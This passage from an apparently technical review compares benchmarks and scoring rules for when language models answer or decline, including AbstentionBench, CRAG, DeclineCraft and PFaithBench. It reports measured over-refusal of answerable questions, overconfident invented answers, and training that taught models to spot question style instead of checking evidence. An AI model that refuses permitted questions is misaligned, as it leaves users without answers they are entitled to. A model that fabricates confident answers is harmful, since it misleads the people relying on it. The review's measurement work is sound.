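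Part of the result would hold without an open rubric. At penalty 1, the mitigation also improved all four scores under the usual prompt, so a hidden penalty would encourage developers to adopt it too. The stated rubric matters in the column with no penalty, where the mitigation is a different procedure that never declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues would reply that this is the purpose of the rubric, since a system can only switch procedures if it knows the scoring. But the gains in that column are just 1 to 2 points, for a method that calls the model three times instead of once, and the experiment did not adjust for the extra calls.

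Stating the penalty helped even without the mitigation. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, though Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points. In all but one comparison, the models also refused more as the threshold rose.

The models still didn't refuse enough. Without the mitigation, all four scored below zero at penalties 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A score below zero at penalty 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempts were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A model could also get such a score if it estimated its chances reasonably well but didn't apply the threshold.

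### Whether models follow the stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations with small open models. The main set has 12 checkpoints, from three stages in the training of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints answered short factual questions with rubrics worded like those of Kalai and colleagues. In some runs, an extra line in the prompt told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

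| Refusal rate, % | No rubric | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| The same, with the extra line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| The same, with the extra line | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

The extra line raised the average refusal rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect, and without the extra line the checkpoints refused slightly less often at 0.9 than at 0.5. A higher threshold could not add many refusals when the rate was already above 90%, but it also added at most 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and three other models that refused less often.

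Constant refusal could be reasonable if a model assigned nearly all its answers a probability below 50% of being right. Moon therefore had the checkpoints answer every question and then asked them whether each answer was correct. Moon used known answers to adjust the resulting probabilities and kept only the answers above the threshold. At t = 0.5, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The models with the extra line answered only 7% of the questions, so they could have answered many more and still gained points.

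In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, gave the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to submit it or abstain. The model therefore had little need to judge its own knowledge. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Some seem to have relied partly on their own estimate instead of the given probability, so the score doesn't only measure how well they apply the rule. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its refusals on ordinary questions hardly changed with the threshold.

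Larger commercial models have given mixed results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 that they would lose up to 100 points per error. The models kept answering almost every question, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Two of the three test sets were HLE and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Kalai and colleagues include both HLE and GPQA in their survey of benchmarks they want to change. Their own experiment used only SimpleQA, so its success may not carry over to reasoning tests.

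Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models they reported, but every score stayed below zero. The models were badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, stated an average confidence of 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points. At a penalty of 10 the threshold is already 91%, so much of the improvement probably came from discarding most answers rather than from keeping the correct ones.

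Confidence has some influence on refusals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that in four models, both stated confidence and a separate, calibrated measure helped predict which questions the model would decline. But a model can decline more often when it is unsure without following the exact threshold in the prompt. Moon cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o refused 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

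Training can make models respond to the threshold, but the results so far are fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 90% when asked to reply in a few words. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but it still answered 93% of questions at 0.75 when given the same request.

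These findings affect how to read an open-rubric score, but they don't undermine the argument about incentives, which concerns what developers would do if the tests changed. A high refusal rate at one threshold may be a reaction to the mention of abstaining, so a test needs several thresholds to show whether a model follows the rubric. The four-model experiment varied the threshold, and its models responded in the right direction, though not strongly enough.

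### Behavior when the prompt states no rubric

People who use a chatbot rarely tell it how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use, so a good open-rubric score may not predict how a model behaves with users. In the extreme case, a developer could train a model to be careful only when the prompt includes a rubric, and that model would do well on every open-rubric test but still invent answers for its users.

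Their case for open rubrics is that they remove an obstacle, not that they predict ordinary behavior. If a test that counts only correct answers explicitly asks for guesses, a developer can train a model to decline by default without losing accuracy on that test. GPT-5-mini behaves this way, declining 63% of the questions under the usual prompt and 1.5% when told to guess. But an open rubric doesn't reward declining by default either, so measuring that still requires a test with an ordinary prompt, such as SimpleQA.

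### Who sets the penalty

The right penalty for an error depends on how the model is used. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity could lead to an injury. Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint that matching penalties to real harms is impractical, and that stated thresholds allow objective grading even if they are arbitrary or random. Stating the penalty also answers the complaint that a hidden one is unfair, since every model gets the same instructions.

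Even with an open rubric, which model ranks first can depend on the penalty for errors. Without the mitigation, GPT-5 leads Grok 4 by one point under the stated rubric with no penalty, and Grok 4 leads by four points at a penalty of 1. Testing at several thresholds shows such changes, but a leaderboard that reports a single number has to choose how to weight the thresholds.

Credit and penalty scores are equivalent at any one threshold, but their plain averages across thresholds can rank models differently. Converting penalty scores to credit scores multiplies the difference between two models by 1 − t, so a 10-point difference stays at 10 points when t = 0 but shrinks to 1 point when t = 0.9. A plain average of penalty scores therefore gives far more weight to high thresholds than a plain average of credit scores does.

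### Scoring how belief is spread

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties consider only the reply a model gives. Two models may choose the same answer while one gives most of its remaining probability to wrong answers and the other gives it to "I don't know". Burns regards the first as more dangerous and proposes the Distributional Correctness Score to tell them apart. It applies to multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. In its standard form, the score is

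(p_c − p_w) × (1 − p_idk),

where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, p_w the total for all wrong answers and p_idk the probability of "I don't know". The score runs from −1 to 1, and full probability on "I don't know" gives 0.

In Burns's example, both models assign 40% probability to the correct answer, which is each model's first choice. The first assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188. The second assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.116. If each model replied with its first choice, both would get full marks under accuracy scoring and under scoring that penalizes errors.

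Burns calculated the score for six small open models on 12 existing benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, all six models scored below zero. The best score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68%.

The score records a difference that a single reply hides, but it doesn't reward honest probabilities. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it puts 100% on the likelier answer, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. A rule under which honest probabilities do best is called a "proper scoring rule". Burns says this score is deliberately not one, because it is meant to reward abstaining over confident errors.

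A model that maximized its expected score would put all its probability on one answer whenever it was more than 50% sure of it, and on "I don't know" when it was less sure. A penalty of 1 rewards exactly the same policy, so optimizing for this score would remove the information about how the model spreads its belief across the options. The score also requires the probability of every option, which a tester can get for multiple-choice questions on an open model but not for free-form questions like those in SimpleQA.

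## Benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions

SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and the open-rubric experiments use only questions that have an answer. Whether a refusal is right then depends on whether the model could have answered correctly, which a tester can't observe directly. Other benchmarks add questions that nobody could answer from the information available, as HalluLens does with its invented names. Refusing these is correct, so the tester can count right and wrong refusals separately.

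### Over-answering and over-refusing

Suppose a test has 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable questions, and a model replies as follows.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable (60) | 54, some of them wrongly | 6 (over-refusing) |
| Unanswerable (40) | 16 (over-answering) | 24 (correct refusals) |

The model answered 16 questions that it should have refused and refused 6 that it should have answered. A model can lower one of these numbers by refusing more or less often, but that can raise the other, so a test has to report both.

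Many papers use precision and recall instead. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which tests a training method, gives the usual formulas. In words and with the numbers above, they are:

- precision = correct refusals / all refusals = 24/30 = 80%
- recall = correct refusals / all unanswerable questions = 24/40 = 60%

Their harmonic mean, F1, is 69%. It is a different measure from SimpleQA's F-score, which is calculated from correct answers.

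Recall doesn't penalize over-refusing. A model that refused all 100 questions would have a recall of 100%, though its precision would be only 40%. Precision depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 600 answerable questions and the model still refused a tenth of them, it would make 60 false refusals, and its precision would fall to 29% (24 of 84). The over-answering rate (16/40, or 40%) and the over-refusing rate (6/60, or 10%) don't depend on the mix, so they are easier to compare between tests. None of these measures shows how many of the 54 answers were right, so most of these benchmarks also report accuracy.

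### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in total. Most of the datasets already existed. The team made three new ones from well-known mathematics and science tests by pairing each original question with a copy that lacks the facts needed to solve it. The benchmark includes six kinds of unanswerable questions.

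| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Future events and unsolved problems |
| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
| Stale | Questions whose answers changed after the model's training |
| Subjective | Moral dilemmas with no generally accepted choice |
| Underspecified context | A word problem with its figures missing |
| Underspecified intent | A question that depends on the country but doesn't name one |

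AbstentionBench defines refusal more broadly than SimpleQA does, counting replies that ask for clarification, add a sufficient caveat or correct a false assumption. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. Its prompt includes the label showing whether the question calls for a refusal, which could bias its verdicts towards that label.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include several intermediate versions from training. The table shows percentages for ten of the models, averaged over the datasets.

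| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77 | 67 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81 | 46 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |

Averaged across datasets, even the best model answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have refused. Recall varied widely, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to close to zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Precision was near 1 on most datasets, so Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall. But precision is also high in any dataset with few answerable questions, so high precision is weak evidence that models rarely refuse answerable questions.

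Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on refusal. Their results for Llama 3.1 support this, with a recall of 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. But in Tülu 3, a set of open models built on Llama 3.1, the 70B version had a recall 14 or 15 points higher than the 8B version after each of three training stages. Size therefore seems to matter under some training recipes, and the conclusion fits Llama's own chat models better than models in general.

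### Training for reasoning

The last two models in the table are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B trained to reason at length before replying. This training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 points but lowered the recall of refusal by 20 and 28 points. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average loss in recall as 24%, which is a difference in percentage points. The two models lost about 35% of their original recall.

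The loss also occurred on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. The models often invented the missing facts and then solved the problem. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but the final reply still gave a definite answer. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another.

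Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards answers a program can check, because it gives no reward for refusing. The Tülu models allow a direct test, since their last training stage is of this kind. That stage lowered recall by only 2 points at 8B and 1 point at 70B, far less than the losses above. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, and its recall was close to GPT-4o's. The two large drops therefore don't show that all reasoning training has the same effect.

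Later results are mostly similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary versions of open models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they refused. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. Prompting them to reason first helped the smallest model slightly but made refusal less reliable in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

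In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to refuse raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision.

### CRAG and the zero for a missing answer

Most unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench have a flaw, such as a false premise or a missing figure. A question without flaws can also be unanswerable if a system has to rely on documents that don't contain the answer. This matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found.

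Meta's *CRAG* (2024) was an early benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems that scored refusals separately from errors. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), a study of fairness in RAG, describes it as containing 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, movies and general knowledge, some with false premises. A perfect answer scores 1, an acceptable one with minor errors 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. "Missing" covers "I don't know", a request for clarification and a system error such as an empty reply. A system's "truthfulness" is its average score.

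If an answer can only be perfect or wrong, the break-even confidence is 50%, as in AA-Omniscience. If it can only be acceptable or wrong, the system gains 0.5 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so answering raises its expected score only when p is above two thirds.

*CRAG* reports that the most advanced language models of the time reached at most 34% accuracy on their own and 44% with simple retrieval. The best commercial systems answered 63% of the questions without any hallucination. CRAG's truthfulness score gives every missing answer zero, even when refusing is the best possible reply, so it doesn't separate right refusals from wrong ones. *The Other Side of the Coin* uses CRAG's questions but drops the penalty for hallucinations and scores only the share of correct answers.

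### Gaps in a product's documents

Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial RAG products in August 2026 on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, three times each. They gave every product the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. A check found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer to their question. The omissions were accidental, but the team kept them to test whether a product would decline to answer when its documents lacked the information.

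A product lost 4 points for a wrong answer and for any answer to a gap question, even a correct one. Do Rosario and colleagues didn't tell the products about this scoring, but they instructed the OpenAI and Gemini products to rely on the documents and to decline otherwise. The third product, CustomGPT.ai, didn't receive that instruction because of a technical limit that the team discovered afterwards.

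| System | Correct | Refused | Gap questions answered | Net score, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 | 86.2 |
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 79.3 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | exempt | −193.3 |

The three products were right in 97% to 98% of their attempts but differed much more in when they declined. Gemini had the highest accuracy but answered nearly all of the 18 gap questions. The other two answered 9 and 12. Even with so few questions, Gemini clearly differs from the other two, but the gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is too small to separate them. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product had the lowest net score of the three.

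CustomGPT.ai refused 45 of the 54 gap trials, a recall of 83%. But it also refused 289 times when the answer was in the documents, so its precision was only 13%. With so few gap questions, any product that refuses regularly will have low precision, but OpenAI's was still about 42%.

In 258 of CustomGPT.ai's 289 false refusals, the search returned no sources, even though the product's documents contained the answer. The product failed, but the language model inside it was right to decline because it had no evidence to work from. A benchmark for RAG products can reasonably count these refusals against the product, but the rate is then weak evidence about the model's judgment.

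### DeclineCraft

A model may also know something that its documents leave out. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) allows for this by asking about facts that should be missing from both the model's knowledge and its documents. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, which keeps adding new items. The models can search the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. The test has 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about content from pages created later.

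One unanswerable question is how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no entry for the item until July 2025. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor and didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, invented a value of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognized in the game and would therefore give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last kind of reply a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an item missing from old pages may still exist today.

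AbstentionBench's grader would probably count the same reply as a refusal, since its instructions include pointing out a mistaken assumption as a form of refusal. The reply is correct when the question is about leopards with wings, but false when it is about copper horse armor, and would mislead a person or program that relied on it.

The team tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration ran without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two further searches initiated by the model. The averages are in percent.

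| | No retrieval | One search | Further searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly refused | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

A single search helped with both kinds of question. Allowing further searches raised accuracy by less than a point and reduced correct refusals by 10 points. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature, then found a passage about Magma Cubes and based its answer on that. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the extra rounds add both more text and a prompt to judge whether the text is sufficient.

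Individual models varied widely. These results, also in percent, are for one search, with reasoning off where a model allows it.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.6 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
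| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0 | 77.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 99.4 | 72.0 | 13.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most correct refusals but also declined a fifth of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B came close to it on correct refusals while attempting almost all the answerable questions, so a high rate of correct refusals doesn't require declining that many answerable ones. The team also used Gemma to help check the questions and grade the answers, but found only a small bias towards models in its own family. Larger open models were more accurate but no better at refusing.

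Without retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered correct refusals by an average of 14 points, and many of the lost refusals became premise denials. With retrieval, the effect varied by model. Thakur and colleagues report that if premise denials counted as refusals, the findings about retrieval would hold but those about reasoning would change. They also didn't tell the models that the game might contain newer items, and a single sentence saying so might prevent many of the denials.

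### PFaithBench

DeclineCraft's answerable and unanswerable questions concern different facts, so one group could be harder for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) remove this problem in their benchmark PFaithBench by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with nearly the same passage without the key fact. For example, one question asks when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The full passage mentions compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852, and the altered one mentions only compulsory education.

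The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs. Some questions need only one passage, while multi-hop questions need facts from several. The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text and to say "I don't know" if that isn't enough. A model over-answers when it answers the version without evidence, and over-refuses when it refuses the version with evidence.

The results have 39 entries for 27 models, because 12 models appear with reasoning both on and off. Over-answering was the more common error in 34 of the 39 entries, based on the published averages (the paper's text gives 35). The table shows a selection of entries, in percent.

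| Model | Over-answering | Over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 33.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 56.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning off | 32.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 |

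Reasoning increased over-answering and reduced over-refusing in 10 of the 12 models tested with it both on and off. This is stronger evidence than AbstentionBench's two model pairs, because each model's weights stay the same in both modes. It also shows that reasoning makes these models more likely to answer in general, which helps when the evidence is there. Qwen3.5 9B is a clear exception, and it had the best overall result with reasoning on. It answered 78% of questions correctly with evidence and refused 83% without it, but did both for only 64% of the question pairs.

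### Changing the mix of training examples

Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on different mixes of questions with and without evidence. When the evidence was missing, the training rewarded a refusal and penalized any answer. When the evidence was present, it rewarded a correct answer, gave nothing for a wrong one and penalized a refusal. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on multi-hop questions are in percent.

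| Training examples with evidence | Over-refusing | Over-answering | Pairs with both replies right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5 | 56.6 | 30.0 |
| 0% | 84.7 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 12.1 | 28.8 | 47.9 |
| 50% | 13.6 | 17.8 | 59.1 |
| 75% | 5.9 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |

Training on only one kind of example taught the model either to refuse nearly everything or to answer everything. Mixed training gave results between these extremes, but they did not change steadily with the proportions. Over-answering was lower at 50% than at 25%, for instance, which might be ordinary variation between training runs.

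With an even mix, over-answering fell by 39 points, over-refusing rose by only 7, and the share of pairs with both replies right nearly doubled. The model refused more often, but it also got better at telling the two situations apart. The gain carried over to questions from a source not used in training, where that share rose from 45% to 77%. Thakur and colleagues got less favorable results from three models that other teams had trained to refuse. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, refused 89% of the questions it should have refused in DeclineCraft, up from 36% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable questions.

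The source of the examples mattered as much as the mix. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used multi-hop questions for all the examples with evidence and single-passage questions for all those without it. Llama 3.1 8B then over-answered 63% of multi-hop questions and over-refused 62% of single-passage ones. When the team swapped the sources, the model over-refused 96% of multi-hop questions and over-answered 83% of single-passage ones. It had largely learned to recognize the type of question instead of checking for evidence. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* found a similar shortcut. Models trained to refuse kept their high scores when the researchers removed the images, because they could tell from the wording alone which questions to decline.

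Like training sets, benchmarks can contain unanswerable questions that differ in style from the answerable ones, and a model can then score well without judging the evidence. PFaithBench's pairs largely prevent this. Thakur and colleagues used one procedure to write both kinds of question, and chose the question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording.

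### Right answers without evidence

Sometimes a model answers without evidence and happens to be right. Gemini's product gave correct answers in 33 of the 53 gap trials it attempted, and Do Rosario and colleagues penalized it 4 points for each. They reason that a company buys such a product to answer from its own documents. An answer from the model's memory doesn't serve that purpose, and the user has no source to check it against. Zhang and colleagues also count such answers as errors, because their prompt restricts the model to the supplied text.

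The objection to penalizing correct gap answers is that the user asked a question and got the right answer. This is fair for public facts, and the rule does affect the scores. If correct gap answers earned a point instead of losing four, OpenAI's lead over Gemini would shrink from about 7 points to about 2. But Gemini would still have scored higher by refusing the gap questions it answered, which would have earned zero. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, its 33 right and 20 wrong answers would have scored 33 − 80 = −47.

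Accuracy on public facts is also a poor guide to accuracy on other documents. Part of PFaithBench pairs the same questions with two sets of passages, one true and one altered to contradict real-world facts. After training only on examples with evidence, Llama 3.1 8B answered almost every question even when the key fact was missing. It gave the expected answer 30% of the time when that answer was true and 2% of the time when it was invented. A company's private records are more like the invented case, because the model has had no chance to learn them. This result supports Do Rosario and colleagues' prediction, which they didn't test, that a model that always answers would fabricate answers about private documents.

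Counting a right answer as a failure is harder to justify in DeclineCraft, where models may use what they know. Some of its unanswerable questions ask whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A player could sensibly guess yes, but Thakur and colleagues want a refusal because neither the old pages nor the model's training establishes the answer. Guessing yes and explaining why would arguably help the player more than saying "I don't know". But few guesses on this test were that good. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B attempted 98% of the unanswerable questions and scored about 20% on them, so refusing would have been better under any penalty above a quarter of a point for a wrong answer.

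## How graders tell a refusal from a hedge or an error

Every rate in these benchmarks depends on how the grader sorts the replies. A plain "I don't know" is easy to sort. But models also guess with a caveat, name two candidates, answer vaguely or dispute the question, and the benchmarks differ in how they grade these replies.

### Five replies to one question

The table uses five sets of rules to classify five invented replies to the SimpleQA question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in 2022 (Wout Weghorst). Two of the sets are new here, those from *HalluScore* and *KARL*. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) is a test of 827 Arabic questions for which people labelled the replies of 17 models. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training models to refuse when they lack the knowledge. "Probably" marks the cases that the written rules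 don't settle.

| Reply | SimpleQA | HalluLens | AbstentionBench | HalluScore | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Not a hallucination | Refusal |
| "I don't know for certain, but I think it was Virgil van Dijk." | Wrong | Probably wrong | Refusal | Not a hallucination | Refusal |
| "It was either Wout Weghorst or Virgil van Dijk." | Wrong | Probably wrong | Probably a refusal | Probably not a hallucination | Probably wrong |
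| "One of the Dutch forwards scored it." | Refusal | Wrong | Not a refusal | Probably not a hallucination | Wrong |
| "No Dutch player scored from open play in that game." | Wrong | Wrong | Refusal | Hallucination | Wrong |

Only the plain refusal gets the same label under every set of rules. On this reading, the five replies contain four hallucinations under HalluLens's rules, three under SimpleQA's and one under HalluScore's. SimpleQA's and KARL's rules each give two refusals, but the second is the vague answer under SimpleQA's and the guess about van Dijk under KARL's.

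A reply that contains "I don't know" and a wrong guess is an error on SimpleQA, because Wei and colleagues count any contradiction of the reference answer as an error, however much the model hedges. KARL's rule counts the same reply as a refusal because it matches set phrases such as "I don't know". AbstentionBench's grader also counts it as a refusal, because it accepts any explicit expression of uncertainty, even if a guess follows.

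SimpleQA Verified would change the grade of the reply with two candidates from "wrong" to "refusal", since the model doesn't commit to either name. SimpleQA grades the vague answer as a refusal because it neither gives nor contradicts the reference answer. HalluLens doesn't count a reply that attempts an answer as a refusal, so the reply is a hallucination unless the grader marks it correct.

The last reply wrongly corrects a valid question. *HalluLens* does not count corrections as refusals, on the grounds that all its questions are valid. AbstentionBench does, which makes sense for questions with false premises, such as those about leopards with wings. But when the question is valid, this rule counts a confident false statement as excessive caution.

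Papers that report SimpleQA results may use different grading rules. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) marks incomplete answers as incorrect, and only answers "too vague to make a factual claim" as not attempted. If a model names one of Barack Obama's two daughters and says it is unsure about the other, its answer counts as a refusal under the original SimpleQA rules, but would probably count as an error under the *Cortex* rules.

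### Wrong answers given with doubt

Alansari and Luqman classify a false answer as a hallucination if the model states it as fact, and as a different kind of error if the model expresses uncertainty or hesitation. Their annotators also label an answer as a hallucination if it relies on phrases such as "many people believe", because these don't express the model's own doubt.

A good argument for this rule is that a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps van Dijk" gives the user a reason to check the answer, which "Virgil van Dijk" alone does not. The definition also fits the ordinary idea of a hallucination as a wrong answer stated as fact.

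But under this rule, a hedged guess may still be right and can never count as a hallucination, so a model could lower its hallucination rate to near zero by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. SimpleQA's rule prevents this, but it treats a careful guess and a confident invention alike. The difference between the two rules may have had little effect on HalluScore's published results, because the prompt asked for brief answers without details, which left little room for caveats.

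### How often graders are right

*HalluLens* reports that its grader, Llama 3.1 70B, is 96.67% accurate at spotting refusals and 95.56% accurate at judging correctness. If the errors are independent, the grader would judge about 92% of the replies that go through both checks correctly on both. The figures don't show whether it more often mistakes refusals for answers or answers for refusals, which strongly affects the reported rates.

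SimpleQA's grader did better, with error rates of about 1% and 1.5% in two small checks by its developers. But the second check used short answers written by a person, and models tend to write longer replies that are harder to classify.

Haas and colleagues found four kinds of reply on which repeated runs of that grader disagreed. For two kinds, the runs disagreed about whether the reply was correct. These were right answers with extra information and numbers close to the reference, such as 180 stars an hour when the reference was 200. For the other two, the runs disagreed about whether the model had attempted an answer. One model replied that it could find no Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán born in 1988 and asked for more details. Another was asked how many years a character in the series "Severance" had worked in his department, for which the reference answer is seven. It replied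 that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there for a very long time.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked three possible graders for AbstentionBench against human labels. They sampled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and annotators discussed every case they disagreed on. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| Grader | Accuracy | Share of real refusals it caught | Share of its "refusal" verdicts that were right | Refusals counted per 100 real ones |
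|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 83% | 86% | 97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | 94% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% | 96% | 80 |

The graders are nearly equal in accuracy but would produce different refusal rates. For every 100 actual refusals, Llama 3.1 8B missed 17 and wrongly labeled about 14 other replies as refusals, so its total was nearly right. The two larger graders rarely mislabeled other replies as refusals, so little offset the refusals they missed, and their totals were a fifth too low. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 8B model because it caught the most refusals and cost the least. It was a reasonable choice for estimating a total, though many of its individual labels are wrong. The percentages also depend on the sample, which the team balanced to include both kinds of reply and both kinds of grader mistake.

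Sometimes a grader returns no usable verdict, and papers handle this differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which uses GPT-5-mini as its grader, records such cases as "not attempted", so the grader's failure counts as a refusal by the tested model. AbstentionBench excludes replies from its accuracy figures if the correctness grader gives an invalid verdict. FACTS Parametric uses its fourth grade, "unknown".

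### The same answers under two labelling rules

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a rule matters. They took 300 questions from three existing datasets and had three small open models answer each one. A human annotator labelled each of the 900 answers as hallucinated or not. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of those.

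Seven language models graded the same answers under different instructions. One rule, called the support rule here, defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support. The correctness rule requires a contradiction or a specific false detail. If the reference is "Blue" and the model answers "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean", the added detail is true but absent from the reference, so the answer is a hallucination only under the support rule. The correctness rule also excludes refusals and vague answers unless they contain a specific falsehood, while the instructions for the support rule don't mention refusals.

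The table shows the percentage of answers that three of the seven graders labelled as hallucinations. The graders' rates are calculated from the study's error counts.

| Labels from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4, support rule | 79 | 81 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness rule | 38 | 47 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support rule | 45 | 48 | 54 |
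| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness rule | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B, support rule | 59 | 52 | 58 |
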